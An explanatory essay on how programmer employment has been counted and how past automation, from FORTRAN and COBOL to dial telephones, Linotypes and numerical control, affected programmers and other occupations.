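The number of programmers in 2024 depends heavily on the source. The Bureau's projections put it at 121,200, its household survey at 325,000, and Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which uses a separate Census household survey, at 297,506. DeLong's figure of 250,000 for 2025 falls between the Bureau's two counts for that year, but his 2.25 million developers are about half a million more than the Bureau's. The projections put programmers and developers together at about 1.8 million in 2024, between three and four times DeLong's figure for programmers in 1995, not five times.

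In March 2025, *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the number of programmers had fallen to its lowest level since 1980, with a steep drop after ChatGPT appeared. The household survey's count fell by 97,000, nearly a quarter, between 2022 and 2024. But it had fallen by 197,000 between 2000 and 2003, long before generative AI, and it rose by 27,000 in 2025. Payroll studies since 2022 are better suited to measuring AI's effect.

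### How much of the fall is reclassification

The best clue is the gap between the two surveys. From 2009 to 2025, the employer survey's count of programmers fell by 75 per cent, while the household survey's fell by 18 per cent. If the jobs had simply disappeared, the two counts should have fallen by similar proportions. If the employer count had also fallen by 18 per cent, it would have been about 300,000 in 2025 instead of 92,230. By this rough measure, about three quarters of its fall comes from differences in how people classify the work, and no more than a quarter from jobs that ended.

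This estimate is approximate because the household figures leave out part-time workers and changes in the Bureau's methods affect comparisons over time. The job site Orbyt Jobs repeats the Bureau's warning against treating the employer survey as a time series. Some of the 18 per cent may reflect relabelling, since people who once called themselves programmers may now say "software engineer".

Reclassification explains much less of the growth in developers. Between 2010 and 2024, the number of programmers in the projections fell by about 242,000, while the number of developers rose by about 781,000. Even if every lost programming job had become a developer's job, this would explain less than a third of the increase. The two groups together grew by about 42 per cent. These are net totals, however, so we can't tell from them whether the people who lost programming jobs became developers.

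### The Bureau's projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developer jobs to keep growing and programmer jobs to keep shrinking, but its growth projections for developers have fallen. It projected growth of about 18 per cent for developers from 2023 to 2033. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the following year's projection as 16 per cent, and the one published in August 2026 is 10 per cent, from 1,717,800 jobs in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. For programmers, the Bureau projected declines of 9.6, 6 and 7.3 per cent over the same three periods. The 7.3 per cent figure comes from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which also gives 4,400 openings a year for programmers and 95,300 for developers.

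The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to use AI to automate repetitive programming tasks, and expects some of the more skilled tasks to pass to developers. But its projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, because the Bureau had no data on how AI would affect productivity in different industries. *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that if progress is much faster, the Bureau's methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projected 10 per cent growth in developer jobs is therefore weak evidence about how coding agents will affect those jobs.

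## Earlier attempts to automate programming

The Bureau's projections assume a historical pace that already reflects some seventy years of tools meant to reduce the need for programmers. Alan Turing predicted such tools in 1947, when hardly anyone programmed for a living, and he expected programmers to resist them.

### Turing's masters and servants

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (published in *The Essential Turing*, 2004), Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory had not yet built ACE, but he estimated that it would do the work of about 10,000 human computers. He therefore expected large-scale hand computing to die out, though people would still do small jobs such as putting values into a formula.

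Turing also thought ACE would create new work for a great many able mathematicians. Most of its problems would be too big for anyone to have attempted by hand, and somebody would have to put them into a suitable form. A human computer can usually tell by common sense roughly how accurate an answer is, but ACE's users could not rely on that, so mathematicians would have to prove limits on the error.

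In a 1947 lecture on the ACE, a computer then being designed, Alan Turing divided the machine's staff into "masters" and "servants". The servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data. The masters would plan its "instruction tables", now called programs. In time, he said, the machine would take over both jobs. Mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device that followed a curve could replace the "girls" who read values off it and punched them on cards. The masters were liable to be replaced because, "as soon as any technique becomes at all stereotyped", someone could write instruction tables that let the machine carry it out by itself.

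Turing thought the masters might refuse to let machines take over their work. They would surround it with mystery and, whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion, offer excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction a very real danger. He didn't say when machines would take over, but he thought they could do so only for techniques that people understood well enough to reduce to rules. Masters who kept inventing new techniques would therefore keep some of their work.

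John Backus, who led the development of FORTRAN at IBM, described programmers much like Turing's masters in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976). He recalled that many of them saw themselves as a "priesthood" guarding skills too complex for ordinary people. Some even opposed letting users enter decimal numbers. They welcomed simple aids that spared them clerical drudgery, but derided plans to let outsiders program.

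Backus was describing people who had scorned his own project, but he gave better reasons for their skepticism in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). He wrote that the early systems for making programming easier typically slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Their promoters had advertised almost human powers of understanding, but users found clumsy programs full of exceptions. A programmer who had tried one of these systems could reasonably doubt the next, even with no job to protect.

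### One formula, by hand and in FORTRAN

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant having the machine translate a more convenient notation into its own instructions. Grace Hopper, who had programmed the Harvard calculator during the war and then worked on UNIVAC, explained the idea in *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) using the formula y = e^(−x²) sin cx, which she split into five steps.

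| Step | Calculation | Result when x = 1 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = x² | 1 |
| 2 | v = e^(−u) | 0.3679 |
| 3 | w = cx | 2 |
| 4 | z = sin w | 0.9093 |
| 5 | y = v × z | 0.3345 |

Each step took several machine instructions. For the first, the machine had to fetch x from the store, multiply it by itself and put the result in the place for u. The second and fourth steps each needed a *subroutine*, a ready-made sequence of instructions for a common job. Anyone who copied a subroutine into a program by hand had to change the addresses in it, because the instructions were now in a different part of the store.

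With Hopper's first *compiler*, a program that produces other programs, the user wrote one line for each step, giving the operation's code from a catalogue and the numbers of the quantities involved. The machine then copied the right subroutines from magnetic tape and adjusted their addresses. In FORTRAN, the user did not even have to split up the formula:

`Y = EXPF(-X**2) * SINF(C*X)`

In FORTRAN, a programmer could write a formula using one asterisk for multiplication and two for powers. The compiler worked out the order of the steps, chose the instructions and decided where to keep each intermediate result.

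Backus thought programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as those written by hand. Earlier machines had spent most of their time on slow arithmetic subroutines, which hid waste elsewhere in a program. IBM's 704 had circuits that did this arithmetic ten times faster, so inefficient compiled code would have been easy to spot. Late in 1954, Backus told customers that the compiler would take about six months, but it wasn't ready until April 1957.

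*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who, after a one-day course and some time with the manual, wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and that the hand-coded version would not have run appreciably faster. The team chose this example themselves and warned that such cases seldom give a good measure of a system's usefulness. But customers adopted FORTRAN quickly, and by the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half the instructions for the 66 or so IBM 704s in use.

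### What the compiler left to people

The programmer's first run gave the wrong output because he had made a mistake in one of his 47 statements. He found the mistake by studying the results, corrected it and compiled the program again. In 1954 Backus's group had predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this hopelessly optimistic. The compiler eliminated mistakes in translation, but programmers could still make mistakes about what to calculate.

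In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955), a talk at Louisiana State University, Grace Hopper said that analysing, defining and planning a problem took 85 per cent of the preparation time, while coding and debugging took 15 per cent. Automatic coding would greatly shorten only the coding and debugging. She warned that it could not define a problem, and that telling a computer to "write my payroll checks" and pushing a button was still science fiction.

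By her figures, a perfect compiler would have made preparation only about 1.2 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.85). Backus and colleagues expected a much larger gain. They estimated that preparation made up about two thirds of the cost of solving a scientific problem, and that making the general plan was often a small job compared with working out and coding the machine's procedures. They hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work it had been.

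Hopper probably drew the line between planning and coding in a different place from Backus and colleagues. She counted a detailed flow chart for a particular computer as programming, while they grouped devising the machine's procedures with coding them. Her 15 per cent understates how much FORTRAN could save, because FORTRAN took over some of the work she assigned to programmers, such as deciding how to keep count of repeated steps.

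*Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), the notes for a summer course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists eight stages in preparing and running a program. The lecturers considered coding, typing and debugging routine enough to mechanise. The only change they thought nobody could mechanise was replacing terms that only a human understands with terms a machine can handle. They argued that words often depend on context that people know intuitively but cannot define, so no one could write rules for interpreting them. Language models now interpret such words without anyone writing those rules.

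Compilers arrived when programmers were scarce. In *Use of Automatic Programming* (Bauer, 1956), notes for another summer course, Bauer expected the available computer time to grow at least fourfold during 1956 and could not see how staff training would keep pace. If the number of problems had also grown fourfold, preparing them would have taken 3.4 times as much work as before, even with Hopper's maximum saving of 15 per cent. If nearly all of that work was coding and debugging, and FORTRAN cut coding and debugging to a fifth, the total would instead have fallen by about 20 per cent. The effect on jobs therefore depended on both how much of the work compilers removed and how fast computing grew.

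### Whether there were coders to replace

Hopper told her audience at Louisiana State University that automatic coding's greatest advantage was "the replacement of the coder by the computer". By a coder she meant a person who turned a programmer's flow chart into machine instructions. According to De Mol and Bullynck, however, hardly any employers had separate coders. This weakens the comparison with human computers, because compilers may not have eliminated a separate occupation.

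At the MIT conference in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups distinguished coders from programmers, and only one company, Douglas Aircraft, strictly separated the two. The two historians also searched the trade magazines and found "coder", meaning a person, 28 times in 1955, in three articles, all by Hopper and her team. Those 28 mentions made up 60 per cent of the total from 1954 to 1960, which implies fewer than 50 over the whole period.

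The division between programmers and coders had some basis in practice. Goldstine and von Neumann had modelled their stages of planning and coding on the way the Army's laboratory at Aberdeen organised hand calculation. UNIVAC's makers specified separate jobs for programmers and coders in 1949, but had dropped the distinction by the time their first machine was running in 1951. Hopper admitted in 1954 that nobody had ever clearly made the distinction. She thought "coder" had probably begun as a step on the salary scale between trainee and programmer.

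De Mol and Bullynck conclude that Hopper separated the coder's job from the programmer's in order to promote automatic coding. A machine that replaced a coder sounded more useful, and less threatening to programmers, than one that did part of a programmer's work. The point about threatening programmers is only a plausible guess, because Hopper was talking to people who bought machines as well as to programmers.

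Ensmenger treats the division between planning and coding as real, and other historians have repeated it. *Programmer vs. coder vs. software developer vs. software engineer*, a post to a historians' mailing list, describes the coder as "sort of like a human compiler". Trade magazines are an imperfect record of low-status work, and the division does appear in eight of the fifty groups. Ensmenger's evidence about the low status of coding also holds if the same person did the planning and the coding. In *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, he describes the programmer's identity as something people kept renegotiating throughout the 1950s and 1960s, so titles may have differed from one employer to the next.

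If most coders were also programmers, compilers took over only part of their job and displaced few people. The history of compilers is then a poor guide to what happens when a machine takes over most of a job at once, as the electronic computer did with hand calculation.

### COBOL and the manager who would read programs

FORTRAN was for scientists and engineers. Businesses needed programs to handle payrolls, bills and stock records, and Hopper predicted in 1955 that they would write them in a notation close to plain English. Her company's version was FLOW-MATIC, which its makers promised would shift the work "from detailed coding to problem definition and system analysis". In 1959 a committee of computer makers and users, backed by the US Department of Defense, set out to design a common business language, which became COBOL. According to HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages,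 the committee agreed to review FLOW-MATIC, FORTRAN and several rival systems.

Its supporters promised that managers would be able to read programs, that programmers would need less training, and that the same program would run on different makers' machines. A line of COBOL might read:

`MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY.`

A manager can understand this line and may notice that it ignores overtime. But somebody still has to find out how the company pays overtime, including what happens on public holidays and who counts as part-time. Hopper had expected "gross-pay" to need a different subroutine in every company, unlike the sine of a number, which is the same everywhere.

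COBOL compilers automatically translated programs into machine instructions, and the language made it much easier to move programs between computers. In December 1960, programmers ran the same COBOL program on machines from two manufacturers with only small changes. Few managers wrote programs, though, and "COBOL programmer" became a common job. The 1970 census counted about 160,000 programmers in the United States. Their number had grown mainly because businesses were buying computers, and nobody knows how many programmers those businesses would have hired if everyone had still written machine instructions.

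Engineers also tried to reduce the work by reusing finished programs. Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* describes a 1968 NATO conference at which Doug McIlroy complained that the software industry was "not industrialized". McIlroy wanted manufacturers to sell standard software parts from catalogues, as they did machine parts. Turing had proposed a similar shelf of standard instruction tables for common problems on ACE in 1947. Programmers eventually got huge collections of ready-made components, most of them free.

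### James Martin's applications without programmers

James Martin, a consultant who had worked for IBM, published *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1981 (often dated 1982). He argued that computers were multiplying much faster than programmers and that companies already had long backlogs of unwritten programs. He proposed that the people who needed the programs create them.

They would use *fourth-generation languages*, in which the user describes the wanted result and leaves the procedure to the machine. (The first three generations were machine code, assembly language and languages like COBOL.) In SQL, a language for databases, a clerk who wants a list of customers owing more than $1,000 can write:

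`SELECT NAME, BALANCE FROM CUSTOMERS WHERE BALANCE > 1000`

A COBOL programmer would have had to write instructions for opening the file, reading each record, testing the balance and printing the names of the customers who qualified. The database system now did all this, and report generators laid out the results on the page.

Martin was right that people without programming jobs would create a great many applications, and office workers wrote queries and built spreadsheets in huge numbers. But their programs added to those of professional programmers more than they replaced them. Programmers also used the new languages, and companies asked them for larger systems. The American household survey counted about 443,000 programmers in 1983, and 689,000 in full-time jobs alone in 2000.

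### Computer-aided software engineering

Martin also championed the next attempt, *computer-aided software engineering* (CASE). In the 1980s, its suppliers promised that analysts would draw diagrams of a business and its data, and that tools would check the diagrams and generate the program from them. Programmers would no longer have to write most of the code by hand, and analysts would update the diagrams when the business changed.

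CASE tools found data that one part of a design used but no other part supplied, created database definitions, and generated much of the COBOL for routine screens and reports. But analysts still had to work out what the diagrams should contain, and drawing a complicated rule precisely could take as much care as coding it. Programmers often edited the generated code directly, so it no longer matched the diagrams. In 1993 the US General Accounting Office found little evidence that CASE tools improved quality or productivity.

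IBM announced an ambitious plan in 1989 to connect different suppliers' CASE tools, but gave it up within a few years. Code generation survived in narrower tools, such as those for laying out screens. The number of programmers kept growing through the 1990s, while the number of systems analysts and computer scientists grew much faster. CASE's supporters had wanted this shift towards analysis, but their tools can't have caused much of it, since most companies never used them widely.

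### Brooks's essential and accidental difficulty

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why he expected such tools to disappoint. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. *Essential* difficulties belong to the problem itself, such as working out how the parts of a payroll should fit together. *Accidental* difficulties come from the means of expressing the solution, such as having to translate it into machine instructions. He used "accidental" in the old philosophical sense of "incidental", not "by chance".

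Brooks gave four reasons why software is inherently difficult. It is complex, with few repeated parts. It has to conform to rules that other people made, such as tax laws, often without regard for consistency. People keep wanting to change it. It also has no natural shape in space, so no single drawing can show all of it, which was a problem for CASE.

Brooks predicted that no single development would improve productivity tenfold within ten years. If accidental difficulties took up half the effort, removing all of them would make the work only twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require them to take up at least nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks thought high-level languages and better computers had already removed too much of the accidental difficulty for that. He credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain.

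He was also sceptical of automatic programming, and quoted the computer scientist David Parnas's remark that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. That describes FORTRAN, COBOL and fourth-generation languages well, since a person still decided what the program should do and how its main parts should work together.

Brooks's limit applies to tools that remove only accidental difficulty, but coding agents also plan and test, so they take on some of the essential work. By Hopper's figures, a machine that did all the coding and debugging would also have to do about 88 per cent of the analysis and planning to make preparation ten times faster. Brooks's argument doesn't rule this out, because he called a difficulty essential if it belonged to the problem, whether or not a machine could deal with it.

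Deciding what a program should do is harder to hand over to an agent. Suppose a company asks an agent for a payroll program, but its personnel and finance departments disagree about whether travelling time counts as overtime. If the agent can read both departments' rules, it can find the disagreement and explain what each choice would cost, but it cannot settle the matter unless somebody gives it the authority. If nobody notices the disagreement, the agent may write the program and its tests on the same wrong assumption, and every test will pass. Katherine Johnson's check of John Glenn's orbit had the same weakness, because she used the same equations as the computer.

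This leaves work for people, but not necessarily for programmers. The finance director can decide about overtime without knowing how to write code. In 1952 Hopper hoped that once compilers took over the "dull labor of writing and checking programs", the programmer could go back to being a mathematician. Many of today's programmers have no earlier occupation to go back to.

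## What automation did to other occupations

The number of programmers grew as FORTRAN took over much of the coding, but human computers disappeared when electronic computers took over the arithmetic. Among other occupations, some have grown with automation, some have shrunk, and some have grown at first and then shrunk. Prices and demand explain much of the difference.

### A model of machines and jobs

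Suppose people do all the work of making a product, and each unit costs 1. A machine then takes over a share *s* of the work, leaving people with 1 − *s*, and costs *m* per unit. If wages stay the same and the price equals the cost, the new price is (1 − *s*) + *m*.

Buyers respond to the lower price. The demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity they buy rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant, they now buy 1 / ((1 − s) + m)^e times as much as before. Each unit needs only 1 − s as much labour, so

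`employment relative to before = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + m)^e`

If a machine costing 0.05 per unit does half the work on a product that originally cost 1 in labour, the price falls to 0.55. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, buyers then want about 3.3 times as much. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment rises to about 1.65 times its original level.

| Machine's share of the work | Price | Quantity sold (e = 2) | Employment (e = 2) | Employment (e = 0.5) |
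|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 278 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 0.051 | 384 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 2, employment peaks when the machine does 95 per cent of the work. Up to that point, each improvement lowers the price enough for sales to grow faster than the labour in each unit shrinks. After that, sales grow too slowly to make up for the lost labour, because the machine still costs 0.05, which limits how far the price can fall. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the remaining labour in each unit by nine tenths but the price by only 15 per cent, so sales rise by 38 per cent and employment falls by 86 per cent.

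In general, employment is highest when 1 − s = m / (e − 1). A cheaper machine therefore makes employment peak later and at a higher level. If the elasticity is 1 or less, employment has no peak, and every improvement in the machine reduces the number of jobs.

An occupation can follow this curve for decades. If the share of the work left to people halved every ten years, employment would grow for about 43 years and fall below its original level only after about 85. Anyone who looked at the first four decades would correctly conclude that the machine had created jobs during that time.

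In 1893 the English economist Hobson wrote that halving the price of one class of goods might treble or quadruple consumption, while halving the price of another might raise it by only 20 per cent. Those figures correspond to elasticities of about 1.6 to 2 for the first class and about 0.3 for the second. He concluded that nobody could work out in advance whether machinery would add or remove jobs.

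Weaving is the best-known example of an occupation that grew despite automation. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reports that machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers rose. Output must therefore have grown more than fiftyfold.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, argues that employment growth can also turn into decline because the elasticity of demand falls. People who own one shirt will buy several more when cloth gets cheaper, but people with full wardrobes won't. If the machine's share of the work rises from 50 to 75 per cent, employment rises by about two thirds when the elasticity is 2, but falls by about a third when it is 0.5. So jobs can disappear because demand is satiated, long before a machine can do all the work.

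Automation may have increased the number of bank tellers for a time. Cash machines took over much of their work, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. By Bessen's figures, the number of full-time equivalent tellers in the United States grew by 2 per cent a year after 2000. The number has fallen since Bessen wrote in 2016, as customers moved to online banking.

### What the model leaves out

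The model includes only one occupation, but in practice a machine may help one group of workers take over another group's job. In the 1980s, desktop publishing let designers take over typesetters' work. Designers used to draw a page, send it out for typesetting, mark corrections and send it back. With the new software they could make the changes themselves, so employers hired more designers and fewer typesetters.

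Bessen tried to measure how computer use affected employment in American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Employment grew by about 1.7 per cent a year more in an occupation with average computer use than in one with none. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more, and after allowing for that, the gain was only 0.45 per cent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought computers first for work that was already growing.

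The model also leaves out new kinds of work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation displaces people from some tasks, but that higher productivity and new tasks can raise the demand for labour again. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo expect firms to find new uses for workers once automation has made workers plentiful. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by David Autor and colleagues, says new work pays a premium because few people yet have the expertise for it. But new work may go to different people from those who lost the old work, and it may arrive years later.

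Finally, the model holds wages constant, but automation can change how many people are able to do a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes over. MIT lecture slides (2026) illustrate the argument with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

| Tasks automated | Expertise the remaining work needs | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
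| The expert ones | Falls | Rises | Stay the same or fall |
| The routine ones | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Rise |

If a machine does the difficult part of a job, more people can do the rest, and they compete for the work. Thompson's example, quoted by MIT Sloan, is taxi driving. Knowing a city's streets was a valuable skill until satellite navigation made it unnecessary, so there are now many more drivers and they earn less. If the machine does the easy part, fewer people qualify for the work that remains, and they can charge more for it.

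Autor and Thompson studied more than 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, using the language of job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each one needed. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost tasks to computers, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Counting the tasks a machine can do is therefore not enough to predict an occupation's wages or employment.

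### Three occupations in the census

These figures come from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, a set of historical tables that also covers detailed occupations. They include people in all industries.

| Year | Telephone operators | Compositors and typesetters | Elevator operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 19,000 | – | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 98,000 | – | 25,000 |
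| 1920 | 190,000 | 140,000 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 249,000 | 184,000 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 214,000 | 181,000 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 375,000 | 182,000 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 372,000 | 183,000 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 420,000 | 163,000 | 37,000 |

The machines that replaced these workers were all on the market by about 1900, but none of the three occupations was smaller in 1950 than in 1920.

### Telephone operators

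Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its staff. Mechanical switching let callers dial numbers themselves. Each turn of the dial sent pulses to the exchange, where equipment connected the call.

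This technology existed by the 1890s, but AT&T started to adopt it only in the late 1910s and finished in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the decision mainly to the growth of the network, which was making manual switching in large cities slow and expensive, and much less to the labour market. That makes the change useful for research, because similar towns switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

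Feigenbaum and Gross dated each city's switch to dial from AT&T's records and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, often within a few minutes. The economists then used the full census returns to compare each city before and after its switch, and with cities that had not switched.

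The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after automation. The job had employed about 2 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

Individual women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 telephone operators for ten years using family trees that genealogists had posted online. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

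The women already working as telephone operators did badly. Ten years after the census that recorded them as operators, those whose city had changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about a third. Operators over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than they could otherwise have expected. Few found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and had taken lower wages.

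Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate was within a few hundredths of a percentage point of what it had been before. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as switchboard operators, and more became waitresses, who earned less. On average their occupations paid about 1 per cent less.

The estimate for these later cohorts is imprecise. The change to dial removed operating jobs for 0.66 per cent of all young women in a city. The estimated effect on their overall employment was 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall as large as the whole loss of operating jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross say they can rule out such a fall only at a significance level a little above 10 per cent. Recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression,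 two settings in which employers had less reason to hire young women.

Their evidence does support Acemoglu and Restrepo on where the replacement jobs came from. Dial service did little to raise productivity, so cheaper telephone calls can't explain the hiring. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries in their city before.

The operators who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more training. White women aged 16 to 25 made up about two thirds of the telephone industry's operators in 1920, but little more than a quarter in 1940. This fits Autor and Thompson's case of a machine taking the routine part of a job. The national number of operators rose again after 1940 because the network grew and because offices, hotels and hospitals ran their own switchboards. According to *Telephone Operators*, an article on the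 engineering history wiki ETHW, AT&T's own workforce of operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. Unions later accused the company of creating "technological unemployment", and it answered that most of the lost jobs had gone through normal turnover.

That defence may be true and still leave out the older women who had planned to stay. The job title caused no such dispute. "Operator" still meant a person, and the equipment got names such as "dial" and "switch".

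### Hand compositors and the Linotype

In 1887 printers still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, by picking out metal letters one at a time. The Linotype let an operator type at a keyboard while the machine cast each line in metal. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) estimates that an operator set type four times as fast as a hand compositor.

He used this to estimate how many compositors the machines could have displaced. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904, each doing the work of four people, which makes 30,000. Many ran for more than one shift, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators worked eight hours to the hand compositor's ten, which lowers it to 36,000. Running the machines took about 11,000 operators, at one and a half per machine, so the net loss would have been about 25,000 jobs if printers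 had produced no more than before.

The actual loss was much smaller. Fifteen New York offices that installed 293 machines cut their printers from 1,512 to 968 by 1895, a fall of 36 per cent, or fewer than two jobs per machine. The loss was limited because most offices put their own compositors in charge of the Linotypes and because demand for typesetting grew, which Barnett remarks a casual observer would not have expected in this trade. Newspapers stopped buying ready-made printing plates of general articles and set their own, and editors threw away finished type more readily because it had cost so little.

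At first the newspaper publishers kept much of the saving as profit, contrary to the model's assumption that price equals cost. From about 1897 competition led them to print bigger papers and led book and job printers to cut their prices. Barnett concludes that growing demand then more than offset the jobs lost to the machine. People in the trade generally believed that newspaper offices that bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as before. Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, since the number of readers was growing.

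In 1889 the International Typographical Union, to which a large share of the affected compositors belonged, ruled that only trained printers could run the machines in offices under its control. It then pressed for an eight-hour day and for pay by time instead of by output. Local unions agreed with employers on lower pay rates, called "learners' scales", so that experienced men could practise at the keyboard.

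This protection hurt apprentices. The union knew they would learn the Linotype faster than the men it was displacing, and kept them away from the machine. In 1893 it let apprentices use the Linotype in their final year, but a year later it cut this to the last six weeks, for the few who had formal indentures. In 1903 employers were first allowed to use type that apprentices had set in their last three months. When the telephone system was automated, existing workers bore most of the harm and newcomers adjusted, whereas the printers' union shifted some of the harm to newcomers.

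Compositors in Melbourne fared worse at first. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum there, *The Age* cut its compositors from 120 to 44 when Linotypes arrived. Those who stayed in the trade did well. In 1926 operators at the *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic male wage. The trade was still closed to women.

Keyboard operators kept the old title of compositor alongside the new one of Linotype operator, and the American census counted about as many compositors in 1960 as in 1930, although the workforce had grown by 40 per cent. The occupation fared worse with desktop publishing. Bessen, who wrote one of the early desktop publishing programs before he became an economist, said in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters learned enough about computers to become desktop publishers.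 However, the growth was in graphic design, which required a different skill and had a different title.

### Machinists and who writes the program

A machinist cuts metal parts on a lathe or milling machine, working from a drawing and deciding the order of the cuts, the speed and the tool. After the Second World War, engineers looked for ways to make these machines run by themselves and still switch easily from one part to another. Any method would require someone to prepare the instructions.

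One method of automating machine tools was record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. The other method was numerical control, in which a programmer in an office described the shape mathematically, turned the description into commands for the cutting tool and put them on tape. Numerical control let managers give the programming to someone other than the machinist, who did it himself under record-playback.

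The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* that this difference decided the outcome. The main customer for numerical control was the US Air Force, which was less worried about cost than a private manufacturer. Noble says engineers and managers rejected equally promising methods because those methods left control with skilled workers. Teaching notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. They add that the engineers expected programming to be trivial because they did not know how much machinists knew, and that the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

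Managers certainly noticed the advantage. According to an article by EBSCO, a reference publisher, programmable machines needed only a new program to make a new product, so a machinist no longer had to reset the tool, and this weakened machinists' power on the shop floor. But the article also credits numerical control with solving the technical problem of automating general-purpose tools. A mathematical description can specify curved aircraft parts that are very hard to cut by hand, while a recording can only repeat what somebody has managed to cut. That is a good reason for the Air Force to have chosen numerical control, whether or not anyone wanted to control machinists.

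Numerical control led to job losses, though they are hard to date. The Census Bureau counted 521,000 machinists in 1960 and 390,000 in 1970, while toolmakers rose from 188,000 to 207,000. Numerical control was still spreading then, so other changes probably caused much of the fall. *Forces of Production* gives a history of the dispute, but a later study, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, has better evidence on employment, covering 1970 to 2010. The researchers used the mix of tools each industry started with to predict how far it would move to computer control. More exposed industries became more productive and cut production jobs. Unlike in nineteenth-century weaving, demand did not grow enough to offset the labour saved.

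Some machinists went back to school. In the most exposed places, workers moved from metal manufacturing into other types of manufacturing, and union members largely escaped the losses. This supports Noble's general argument that bargaining power affects who bears the losses from a new machine. These findings don't show what happened to the pay of the machinists who stayed, which would depend on whether they also learned to program.

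"Machinist" is still a job title, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the people who program computer-controlled tools as a separate occupation, one that did not exist in 1945. These programmers took over the work machinists did before cutting, much as the first computer programmers took over the planning of hand calculation.

### Elevator operators

Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census had disappeared by 2010. Many had, mostly because customers no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because the technology behind the job became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, a report on his work, gives 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence.

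Bessen's findings don't show that automation rarely puts people out of work, because he counted occupations that disappeared, and an occupation can lose nine tenths of its workers and still exist. He also treats technological obsolescence separately from automation, so he does not count the jobs telegraph operators lost to the telephone as losses to automation.

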